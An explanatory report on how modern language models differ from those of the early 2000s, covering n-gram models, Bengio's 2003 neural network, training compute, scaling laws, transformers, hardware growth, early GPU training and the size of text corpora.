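# Compute, training text and the transformer: how modern language models differ from the systems of the early 2000s

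## What is being compared, and how it is measured

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. In *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where the next word is likely to be "blue" or "clear" but not "refrigerator". A language model can also write text by predicting the next word, adding a likely one and repeating the process.

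MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* traces the idea of predicting text to a 1948 paper by Shannon, the founder of information theory. To build the systems behind today's chatbots, developers first train a network on this task, a stage they call pretraining, and then train it further to follow instructions. These systems differ from the models of about 2005 in the amount of computation used in training, the amount of text, and the design of the network. How much each contributed matters for forecasting, because someone who credits computation will expect progress to follow spending on hardware, while someone who credits a new design has to guess when the next one will appear.

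### Language systems of about 2000 to 2007

In the early 2000s developers built a separate program for each task. A parser worked out the grammatical structure of a sentence, a translation system turned French into English, and a question-answering system found replies in a document collection or a database. The Berkeley Restaurant Project, a 1990s dialogue system that supplied some of Jurafsky and Martin's data, answered questions about restaurants in Berkeley, California. The language model was usually one component of such a program. A speech recogniser, for instance, used one to choose "I will be back soonish" over the similar-sounding "I will be bassoon dish".

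The arrangement looks odd now because a single model does all these jobs. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) describes an early case. OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, then tested it on question answering, translation and summarisation without training it for any of them. It could do each to some degree, but performed well below the specialised systems of the day.

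The standard language model of the earlier period was the n-gram model. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and an n-gram model predicts the next word from the n − 1 words before it, using only counts. For pairs of words, or bigrams, the estimate is:

P(next word | previous word) = count(previous word, next word) / count(previous word)

Jurafsky and Martin work this out on a corpus of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". Two of the three sentences begin with "I", so the probability that a sentence starts with "I" is 2/3. The word "am" follows two of the three occurrences of "I" (2/3), "Sam" follows one of the two occurrences of "am" (1/2), and one of the two occurrences of "Sam" ends a sentence (1/2). The probability of the sentence "I am Sam" is the product of these, 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/9.

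The same table gives "I like ham" a probability of zero, even though the sentence is good English and all three words occur in the corpus. "Like" never comes directly after "I" in the corpus, so that pair has a count of zero, which makes the whole product zero.

More text helps less than one might expect because the number of possible word sequences grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000^5, or about 3 × 10^23, five-word sequences. In 2006 Google published counts of five-word sequences from a trillion words of text, which can contain at most a trillion different sequences, or about three in every trillion possible ones. Most possible sequences are gibberish, so this figure overstates the problem, but the problem also occurs in real texts. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, 29,066 of them different. That vocabulary allows about 844 million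 pairs, of which the works can contain at most about one in a thousand. "It cannot be" has only six continuations in the plays and poems, so a model that counts four-word sequences mostly reproduces Shakespeare's own lines.

Engineers dealt with the zeros by smoothing, which takes a little probability from sequences in the corpus and spreads it over the missing ones. The crudest version adds one to every count. So many sequences are missing from the restaurant corpus that this cuts the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26, which is far too much. Better versions fall back on shorter sequences when the longer one is missing, which avoids the zeros but means predicting from only one or two words of context.

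To compare language models, researchers use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it did not train on. For a test text of N words it is the inverse of the probability the model gives the whole text, scaled to a single word:

perplexity = P(w₁ w₂ … w_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives each of three colours a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3. If it instead gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, its perplexity on the test text "red red red red blue" is 1.89. Jurafsky and Martin trained models on 38 million words of the Wall Street Journal and measured perplexities of 962 for single-word frequencies, 170 for two-word sequences (bigrams) and 109 for three-word sequences. Two of their warnings apply to any comparison across decades. Perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies, and a lower perplexity does not guarantee a better translator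 or speech recogniser.

### The first neural language model

Counting also ignores similarities between words, which is a deeper weakness than zero counts. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) points out that a corpus containing "The cat is walking in the bedroom" ought to make "A dog was running in a room" more probable. In an n-gram model, the two sentences have almost nothing in common, because "cat" and "dog" are just different entries in a table.

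Their remedy was a small neural network, usually called the first neural language model, although the paper cites earlier, more limited attempts. Each word in the vocabulary gets a list of 30 to 100 numbers, its feature vector. The network joins the vectors of the preceding words, passes them through an intermediate layer, computes a score for every word in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Training slightly adjusts the vectors and the network's other numbers after each word of the text, to make the word that actually came next more probable. Words that occur in similar contexts, such as "cat" and "dog", should end up with similar vectors, so that training on one sentence about a cat also raises the probability of many sentences about dogs.

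A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The formula in the paper gives about 11.9 million parameters for the largest experiment, which used a vocabulary of 17,964 words and five words of context. That experiment used about 14 million words of Associated Press news from 1995 and 1996. Five passes over the text took about three weeks on a cluster, using 40 Athlon processors running at 1.2 GHz. A smaller experiment used 800,000 words of the Brown corpus, a mixed collection of English texts.

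On the Brown corpus the network reached a perplexity of 252, against 312 for the best n-gram model; on the news text the figures were 109 and 117. Part of the improvement came from word counts, because both of the network's scores come from averaging its predictions with those of a three-word model. On Brown, the same network alone scored 276. The narrower margin on the news text, the larger corpus, is hard to interpret. More text helps n-gram models too, but the network may also have needed more than its three weeks of training. After five passes, Bengio and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting, which is when a model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse on new text. The network's 109 is not directly comparable with the 17.5 that OpenAI reported for GPT-2 on a set of Wikipedia articles, because the texts and vocabularies differ.

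### Counting computation

Current models work on tokens rather than words. A token is a word or a piece of one. Any rare word can be spelled out in pieces, so no word is unknown to the model. In English, a token averages roughly three quarters of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports that 16.2 billion words in one collection of web pages became 22.9 billion tokens, or 0.71 words per token.

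The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A machine's speed is a rate, FLOP per second, written FLOP/s; the training compute of a model is a total, in FLOP. A widely used rule gives that total from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter needed to train on one token. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes 2 FLOP per parameter, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, adding 4, because it calculates how the error would change with small changes both in each parameter and in each of the network's intermediate results.

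GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, is the usual worked example because OpenAI published both inputs. With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives 3.14 × 10^23, based on the more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters. A machine running steadily at 10^15 FLOP/s would take ten years to do that many operations.

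The same rule applies to Bengio's network, because nearly all of its parameters are also used in one multiplication and one addition per word. Five passes over 14 million words count as 70 million words of training. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also counts every repeated pass in the token total. The table compares the result with those for GPT-3 and two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, whose figures come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

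| Model | Parameters | Tokens in training, repeats included | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio's network, 2003 | 11.9 million | 70 million (words) | about 5 × 10^15 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 174.6 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.46 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.63 × 10^23 |

Training GPT-3 took about 60 million times as much computation as training the 2003 network, with nearly 15,000 times as many parameters and over 4,000 times as much text. GPT-3 is no longer a large model, as MIT FutureTech estimates that a current frontier model takes around 10^26 FLOP to train, some 300 times as much as GPT-3.

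The rule is an approximation because it leaves out the computation used to compare positions in the text with one another. Brown and colleagues put this at typically under 10 per cent of the total for the models in their study, but the share grows as a model handles longer stretches of text. Some designs also send each token through only part of the network, in which case only the parameters in that part count. Published totals for the same model can differ slightly too. DeepMind's figure for Gopher is 5.76 × 10^23, about 5 per cent above the one in the table. These differences are all small compared with a factor of 60 million.

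### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its training data or its training compute. This error is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each correct token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes and found that loss fell along smooth curves over several orders of magnitude. When text was plentiful, doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by about 5%.

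Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula that shows the structure more plainly, with N for parameters and D for training tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since no one can be certain what a writer will write next. A/N^α is the loss added by the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited training text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* reports an α of 0.30 and a β of 0.43 from a fit to filtered web pages. With those exponents, doubling the parameters reduces the size term by about 19 per cent and does not change the data term.

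These formulas summarise particular experiments, which can mislead. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and found that size and text should grow in equal proportion, by a little over three times each. They attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of one training schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they were. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also attributes part of it to the earlier study leaving out the parameters that turn tokens into vectors, which the later study counted.

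Hoffmann's team then tested its formula by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the text. Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge in 57 subjects, against 60.0 per cent for Gopher. The result led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget, and that developers now often deliberately train far beyond it to get a small model that is cheap to run.

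### Two network designs

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997). It reads a text one step at a time and carries a memory of fixed size from each step to the next. Learned gates control when information enters and leaves the memory. Researchers in 2005 already had the LSTM, although the 1997 paper reports tests only on artificial data.

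The language models of the early 2000s did not have the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. In a transformer, each position in a text draws directly on the others through an operation called attention, instead of relying on a memory updated step by step. On English-to-German translation, the transformer beat the best earlier systems by more than two points on BLEU, a standard score of translation quality, and took much less time to train.

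Recurrent networks such as the LSTM take longer to train because they must process a text in order. The state at the hundredth word depends on the state at the ninety-ninth, so the two cannot be computed at the same time, however many processors are used. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a transformer can process all the positions of a training text at once, but that the computation needed to compare every pair of positions grows with the square of the text's length. The effects of design and hardware are therefore hard to separate, since part of the transformer's value is that it can keep thousands of processors busy.

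### What each kind of evidence can settle

Hardware records show how much computation a laboratory could have bought in a given year, but not what a model would have learned from it. MIT FutureTech estimates that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $12 billion on the fastest supercomputer of 2012 and $105 million on rented chips in 2026, expressly leaving aside whether the algorithms and text existed. The group also argues that hardware was what limited progress all along, because many of the ideas dated from the 1950s and 1960s and better machines would have brought the missing ideas and text sooner. That argument may be right, but price calculations cannot test it.

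Corpus counts show how much text existed and how much of it anyone could collect, but not whether the text contains what a model needs to learn a given skill. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that larger collections help only when their quality is high.

The best evidence about network design comes from ablations, experiments that replace one component and keep the rest the same, such as training an LSTM and a transformer on identical text. Ablations identify a cause cleanly, but most are small because few laboratories will pay for a very large model that they expect to be worse. A gap between two designs at small scale may widen or close at a larger one. Theory can prove that a network of some design can represent a certain computation, but this doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Statistical studies of published models cover the real history at full size, but compute, text and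 design all changed in the same years, so the data contain few cases in which only one of them changed.

Even perfect evidence would not give compute, training text and the transformer fixed shares of the credit, because the effect of each depends on the others. Kaplan and colleagues found diminishing returns from increasing either the parameters or the text while the other stayed fixed. A network of GPT-3's size trained on Bengio's 14 million words would have 12,500 parameters for every word, enough to memorise the whole text. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens would be largely wasted on a network with 11.9 million parameters.

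## Computing power in 2005 and today

Computing power has grown since 2005 by anywhere from about 75-fold to about 100-billion-fold, depending on whether the measure is chip speed, arithmetic per dollar, machine size or the size of a training run.

| Level | About 2005 | Latest figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One graphics chip, peak speed | GeForce 7800 GTX: 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s | H100: 10^15 FLOP/s | 5,000 |
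| Operations per dollar, at peak speed | 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s × 9.5 × 10^7 seconds (three years) / $599 = 3.2 × 10^16 | 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds / $1.50 = 2.4 × 10^18 | 75 |
| Largest machine, peak speed | BlueGene/L: 3.67 × 10^14 FLOP/s | Colossus 2: 1.5 million × 10^15 = 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 4.1 million |
| Largest known training run of a language model | Bengio's network, 2003: 5 × 10^15 FLOP | Grok 4, 2025: 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 100 billion |

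Peak speed is the rate a chip would reach with all its arithmetic circuits busy all the time.

### Chips and machines

A graphics chip, or GPU (graphics processing unit), calculates the colours of many pixels at once, and the same parallel arithmetic suits neural networks. Nvidia's leading card for computer games in 2005 was the GeForce 7800 GTX. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce 7800 GTX hits store shelves, really* lists its price as $599 and its advertised speed as more than 200 billion operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a chip for data centres, reaches about 10^15 floating-point operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development. That is roughly 5,000 times the GeForce's advertised speed. Nvidia has since released faster chips, so the gap is now larger, but Epoch still counts computing capacity in H100s.

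Some of the gain comes from using more electricity. The H100 draws 700 watts, while the GeForce 7800 GTX draws at most 86, according to the hardware database TechPowerUp. Per watt, the H100 is about 600 times faster.

The fastest computer of 2005 was BlueGene/L, which IBM and the US National Nuclear Security Administration developed for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The November list from TOP500 (2005), which ranks supercomputers, gives it 131,072 processor cores and a peak of 367 trillion FLOP/s. It achieved 280.6 trillion FLOP/s on Linpack, a benchmark that solves a large system of equations. According to TOP500's *November 2005* (2005), the machine had doubled in size in the previous six months, and no other computer had passed 100 trillion FLOP/s. TechRadar's *Blue Gene /L retains top supercomputer title* puts its total memory at 32 tebibytes. That is 256 megabytes per core,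 as much as a single GeForce 7800 GTX had.

The largest known AI data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates its capacity at 1.5 million H100s. The largest AI data centres now draw close to a gigawatt, about 700 times BlueGene/L's 1.4 megawatts. The rest of the ratio of four million, a factor of about 6,000, comes from more computation per watt. However, a data centre is less of a single machine than BlueGene/L was, because its owner can divide it among many separate jobs.

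The two machines also work with numbers of different lengths. Linpack results use 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, because rounding errors can build up over the many steps of a physical simulation. Training a neural network tolerates much cruder rounding, so developers use 16-bit numbers and increasingly 8-bit ones. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, and an H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) lists the GTX 580, Nvidia's gaming card of the early 2010s, at 1,581 billion FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers and 198 billion for 64-bit ones.

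If going from 64 to 32 bits makes a chip eight times faster, as on the GTX 580, and going from 32 to 16 bits doubles its speed again, Colossus 2 would be only about 250,000 times faster than BlueGene/L at 64-bit work. This figure is rough because the GTX 580 is a gaming card, and Nvidia chose to give its gaming cards few 64-bit circuits. The ratio of four million is more relevant for training a network, which doesn't need the extra digits.

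Comparing peak speeds also slightly overstates the advantage of modern hardware. BlueGene/L reached 76 per cent of its peak on Linpack, a task that suits supercomputers well. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s in 72 days. Epoch AI's figures imply that each chip averaged about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 40 per cent of its peak. At 40 per cent of its peak, Colossus 2 would run about two million times as fast as BlueGene/L did on Linpack. The gap would probably be wider for training a neural network, because BlueGene/L would probably have run well below 76 per cent of its peak on that task.

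### What a dollar buys

Prices are harder to compare, because a researcher in 2005 could buy a graphics card in a shop, while developers now rent or build whole data centres. The table spreads the card's $599 price over three years of constant use and compares the result with the $1.50 an hour that MIT FutureTech assumes for renting an H100. The rent also covers electricity, buildings, networks and the owner's profit. Electricity at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour would add almost a quarter to the cost of the 2005 card, and US consumer prices have risen by roughly two thirds since 2005. Correcting for both raises the ratio from 75 to about 150.

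The improvement is far larger when measured from a supercomputer. The blogger dynomight gives a price of $290 million for BlueGene/L but cites no source, and the figure may include a second machine. At that price, BlueGene/L would have delivered about 9 × 10^13 operations per dollar over three years at its Linpack speed. A rented H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak delivers about 10,000 times as many operations per dollar.

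The choice of hardware to start from also affects estimates for later years. MIT FutureTech calculates that the cost of a given amount of computation fell 114-fold between 2012 and 2026, starting from Titan, the fastest supercomputer of 2012. Erdil and Besiroglu instead started from the GTX 580, a graphics card. Two of these cards took five to six days to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that drew wide attention to deep learning in 2012. Their simulation suggests that 16 million of the cards could have completed a training run of 10^26 FLOP in three months. At about $300 each, the cards would have cost around $5 billion.

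The three-month run would have taken up a twelfth of the cards' three-year life, or about $400 million of their value. MIT FutureTech's price for the same run in 2026 is $105 million, about a quarter of that. The 2012 figure leaves out electricity and the network needed to connect the cards, and no one has ever connected 16 million of them. Still, much of the 114-fold fall seems to reflect the difference between a supercomputer and a gaming card rather than progress since 2012.

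### The largest training runs

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest known training run as of mid-2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Someone has probably trained a larger model since Grok 4. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of four to six. At that rate, the largest training run would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by October 2026. Colossus 2 has enough computing power for such a run, since it could do about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 40 per cent of its peak. Broadcom also shipped TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

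But developers don't necessarily use the available hardware to train a single model. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the publication Transformer, describes how leading developers put much of their compute into experiments to find better training methods. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. MIT FutureTech's figure of around 10^26 FLOP for a current frontier model is also well below the trend.

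The developers of closed models released in 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, have not disclosed their training compute. Epoch AI prefers to estimate it from a model's parameters and training text, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. It rates its estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok-3 as high-precision because xAI and Elon Musk disclosed enough about the hardware and training time. According to Epoch AI, the first training run above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3's, in February 2025.

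Where developers give no such details, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score on each curve and takes the median across benchmarks. To check the method, Epoch left out models with known compute one at a time and estimated their compute from the others. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

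Epoch does not apply this method to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because that extra computation also raises their scores. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4, which it labels speculative, is 1.5 × 10^26, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates the total compute that five leading developers use. Those totals combine research, training and the running of finished models, so they give only an upper limit on the size of a single training run.

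The 2005 figure is also uncertain. Someone may have trained a larger neural language model than Bengio's by then, and FLOP are a poor measure of the counting behind n-gram models. Neither uncertainty matters much. If the largest run of 2005 used a hundred times as much compute as Bengio's, the ratio would still be a billion.

The gap in training runs is much wider than the gap in machines because nobody in 2005 trained language models on the largest machines. At its Linpack speed, BlueGene/L could have done all the arithmetic of Bengio's three-week run in about 18 seconds and, by dynomight's estimate, the arithmetic of GPT-2's training in about 41 days. Lawrence Livermore had bought BlueGene/L for work on nuclear weapons, whereas AI companies now build the largest data centres for AI.

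### Better hardware and larger budgets

Since 2020, larger budgets have contributed more to the growth of training runs than better hardware. According to Epoch AI, training compute rose fivefold a year while the cost of training rose 3.5-fold. Cheaper computation accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.4 a year. That fits Epoch's separate finding that performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. Measured in doublings, budgets account for nearly four fifths of the growth in compute. Some of the money paid for longer runs instead of more chips, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training.

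AlexNet's two graphics cards cost about $600 at the price Erdil and Besiroglu give. They estimate that the chips for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost about $400 million (around 20,000 chips at $20,000 each).

This growth will be hard to sustain. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half the growth rate of the largest training runs. A developer can keep expanding its training runs faster than the chip supply grows only by taking a larger share of the chips or by training for longer, and both have limits.

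Over the whole period since 2003, the split is more even. Llama 3.1 405B is easier to analyze than Grok 4 because Meta published its hardware details. Training Llama took about 8 billion times as much computation as training Bengio's model. Bengio's team used 40 processors for three weeks. Meta used 400 times as many for about 3.4 times as long, and each did about 6 million times as many operations per second.

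Comparing the costs requires a guess about the price of Bengio's computers. If each of the 40 processors sat in a computer that cost $1,500 and lasted three years, three weeks of use cost about $1,150. At $1.50 per H100-hour, Meta's run would cost about $41 million. On those assumptions, spending rose about 36,000-fold and the number of operations per dollar rose about 220,000-fold. If Bengio's computers cost twice as much, the first factor halves and the second doubles. Grok 4 took over ten times as much computation as Llama 3.1 405B. At the same price per operation, it also cost over ten times as much, so spending and hardware each contributed a factor of several hundred thousand to the increase in computation from Bengio's run to Grok 4.

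Peak operations per dollar rose only about 75-fold from the GeForce 7800 GTX to the H100. The rest of the factor of 220,000 is due to the low speed Bengio's processors achieved. They averaged about 70 million FLOP/s each, or one operation for every 17 ticks of a 1.2 GHz clock. A GeForce 7800 GTX running at 40 per cent of its peak would have done nearly 3,000 times as much per dollar, which, multiplied by 75, gives about 220,000. Much of the cheap arithmetic that made modern training affordable was therefore already on sale in 2005, but very few people could use it for machine learning.

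### Learning on graphics chips

Owens, Luebke and colleagues wrote in *A Survey of General-Purpose Computation on Graphics Hardware* (2005) that graphics chips were probably the most powerful computing hardware for the money. A $447 ATI X800 XT card could sustain 63 billion FLOP/s, while a 3.7 GHz Pentium 4 had a theoretical peak of 14.8 billion. Graphics hardware was also doubling in speed roughly every six months.

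Its disadvantage was that programmers had to express every calculation as the drawing of a picture. To add two tables of numbers, for example, a programmer stored each table as a texture, the kind of image that a game pastes onto a wall. The programmer then wrote a small program of the type that normally calculates the colour of one pixel, but made it fetch one number from each texture and add the two. Next, the programmer told the card to draw a rectangle with one pixel for each sum. The card ran the program for every pixel, many at a time, and the pixels of the finished picture held the sums.

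Each of these programs could read from anywhere in the textures but could write only to its own pixel and could not pass results to its neighbours. That was awkward for neural networks, which mostly add up long lists of products. The chips also lacked whole-number and 64-bit arithmetic. Owens and colleagues warned that the difficulty came from the nature of graphics hardware and would not disappear within a generation or two.

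Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, trained a small network on graphics cards to recognise handwritten digits. They wanted faster training because a handwriting recogniser could take three weeks or more to train. To add up products, they multiplied the numbers in one drawing step and summed the results over several more. Training needed about twenty different pixel programs.

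Moving data was another problem, because the connection carried about one gigabyte a second from the main processor to the card and far less in the other direction. Steinkraus and colleagues therefore kept the network's parameters on the card and sent it images in groups of 1,000. Even so, the transfers were worthwhile only when the network had at least 300 units in its intermediate layer, which gave the card enough arithmetic to do.

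When the network had 1,000 units, it trained 3.3 times as fast on an Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra graphics card as on a 3 GHz Pentium 4 processor. The Pentium processed 89 images a second, so one pass through the 60,000 training images in the standard digit collection would have taken it about 11 minutes, and the card under four. These figures overstate the card's advantage, because Intel's optimised mathematics library alone made the Pentium 2.2 times as fast. The card was only 1.5 times as fast as the Pentium with that library, and it was slower when the network had 200 units.

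An ATI Radeon X800 trained a network seven times as fast as the basic Pentium program, but the network was unusable because it made about twice as many errors. The card's 24-bit numbers were too imprecise to accumulate the many tiny adjustments made during training. The card ran at only about 3 billion FLOP/s, around 5 per cent of the figure Owens and colleagues gave for the closely related X800 XT.

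The speed was low partly because Steinkraus and colleagues adjusted the network after every image, so the card had to fetch each parameter from memory, use it in a few operations and then fetch it again for the next image. Tom's Hardware's *24 Pipelines of Power! NVIDIA 7800 GTX* lists that newer card's memory speed as 38 gigabytes, or about 9.5 billion 32-bit numbers, a second. To reach its advertised 200 billion FLOP/s, the card would have had to perform about 20 operations on each number it fetched.

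Memory size mattered less at first. The 256 megabytes of a GeForce 7800 GTX could hold 67 million 32-bit numbers, more than enough for the 11.9 million parameters of Bengio's network. GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so storing them would fill 1,300 of these cards, and training would require even more memory.

Bremer, Johnson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore reported larger gains in *Application Kernels on Graphics Processing Units* (2005). Their speed-ups were 24 times for support vector machines, a popular method of classification, and 17 times for hidden Markov models, which speech recognisers of the time relied on. Steinkraus and colleagues had ruled out both methods because they needed too much access to memory. The GeForce 7800 GTX had only about 14 times the peak speed of a Pentium 4, so the larger speed-ups were probably due partly to slow programs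 on the CPU.

In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers write calculations for its chips without expressing them as graphics operations. Groups of parallel calculations could also exchange results through a small, fast memory on the chip. In *Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors*, Catanzaro reported training support vector machines 9 to 35 times as fast as a widely used program on an ordinary processor.

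Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used CUDA to train much larger neural networks. Their deep belief networks learned patterns in unlabelled images, one layer at a time. On a GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 cores and one gigabyte of memory, training ran 12 to 72 times as fast as on an ordinary processor with an optimised mathematics library, and the largest networks gained the most. One with 45 million parameters needed 29 minutes for a million examples, compared with more than a day on the processor. A network with 100 million parameters took about a day instead of several weeks. The published deep belief networks they looked up had between 1.6 million and 3.8 million parameters.

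Data transfer was still slow. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers on the card, the arithmetic took only 0.5 per cent of the roughly 20 milliseconds needed. Like Steinkraus and colleagues, they kept the parameters on the card and sent the examples in large batches. But they adjusted the network once for every 192 examples, so the card could use each parameter many times after fetching it. CUDA was only partly responsible for the rise from 3.3 times to 72, because this change, the larger networks and four years of faster chips also helped.

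Raina and colleagues gave language modelling as an example of how slow training had limited the field. They noted that simple language models could outperform more complex ones because developers could train the simple ones on orders of magnitude more text.

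## How much text could be gathered in 2005 and today

In 2005 a researcher could assemble about 4.5 billion tokens of English from the best-known published collections. FineWeb, a collection of web text that the company Hugging Face released in 2024, contains 15 trillion tokens, over 3,000 times as many. The web itself grew perhaps 20 to 70 times larger in those years, so most of the difference comes from easier access to text.

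Comparisons of the two periods often mix up how much text people had written, how much of it was in digital form, how much an outsider could download, and how much ended up in a training set. In 2005 most books existed only on paper, and Google had announced its plan to scan whole libraries only the previous December. Outsiders could download even less than what was in digital form, because search companies kept their copies of the web to themselves. Developers now discard most of the text they download, so a training set is far smaller than the crawl it came from.

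### Published collections

Some text collections available in 2005 were small because people had prepared them by hand. For the Penn Treebank, annotators marked the grammatical structure of about a million words of the Wall Street Journal, and developers trained parsers on the result. The British National Corpus holds 100 million words of writing and speech, which its compilers chose to represent British English of the late twentieth century. Europarl contains about 30 million words of European Parliament proceedings in each of 11 languages. Translation systems could learn from it because the same speeches appear in every language.

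Larger collections came from text that was already digital. English Gigaword, first published in 2003, has 1.76 billion words from four newswire services. The English Wikipedia had about 900,000 articles at the end of 2005, or 360 million words if an article averaged 400. Project Gutenberg offered about 15,000 free books in early 2005, or 1.5 billion tokens if a book averaged 100,000. Wikipedia, Europarl and Project Gutenberg were free to download, but the other three collections required a licence.

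Google's 2006 word counts came from a much larger body of text. According to the announcement, reposted by KDnuggets (2006), language models had usually relied on at most a few billion words, and Google had increased its own text tenfold three times to reach a trillion. The Linguistic Data Consortium's catalogue entry for *Web 1T 5-gram Version 1* lists 1,024,908,267,229 tokens in 95 billion sentences. That is fewer than 11 tokens a sentence, about half the length of a typical newspaper sentence, so much of the text was probably menus, headings and lists of products. One sample in Google Research's *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* (2006) is "ceramics collectables collectibles", which occurred 55 times.

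A trillion tokens fitted on six DVDs because Google released only the counts. It also left out sequences that occurred fewer than 40 times, which helps explain why the set has fewer distinct five-word sequences (1.18 billion) than four-word ones (1.31 billion). Nobody could reconstruct a page from these files, so they could not be used to train a network on anything longer than five words. The Linguistic Data Consortium also restricted the data to education and research and barred users from passing it on.

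Most of today's open collections come from Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007 that copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how Hugging Face built FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens, from 96 Common Crawl releases. *DataComp-LM* (2024) introduced DCLM-Pool, an almost unfiltered collection of the text of every Common Crawl page from 2013 to 2022. It has about 240 trillion tokens and takes up 340 terabytes compressed. HPLT 3.0, which a European research project released in 2025, has 30 trillion tokens in nearly 200 languages.

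Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often disclose how much text they used for training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024. In 2025, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion. These totals count text again each time it is repeated in training, and some include text that other language models wrote.

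The table converts words to tokens at four tokens for every three words, except for Google's counts, which treat each word or punctuation mark as a token.

| Collection | Tokens | Size relative to English Gigaword |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, Wall Street Journal part | 1.3 million | 0.0006 |
| Europarl, English part | 40 million | 0.02 |
| British National Corpus | 130 million | 0.06 |
| English Wikipedia, end of 2005 | 480 million | 0.2 |
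| Project Gutenberg, early 2005 | 1.5 billion | 0.6 |
| English Gigaword, 2003 | 2.35 billion | 1 |
| Web 1T, 2006 (counts only) | 1.02 trillion | 440 |
| FineWeb, 2024 | 15 trillion | 6,400 |
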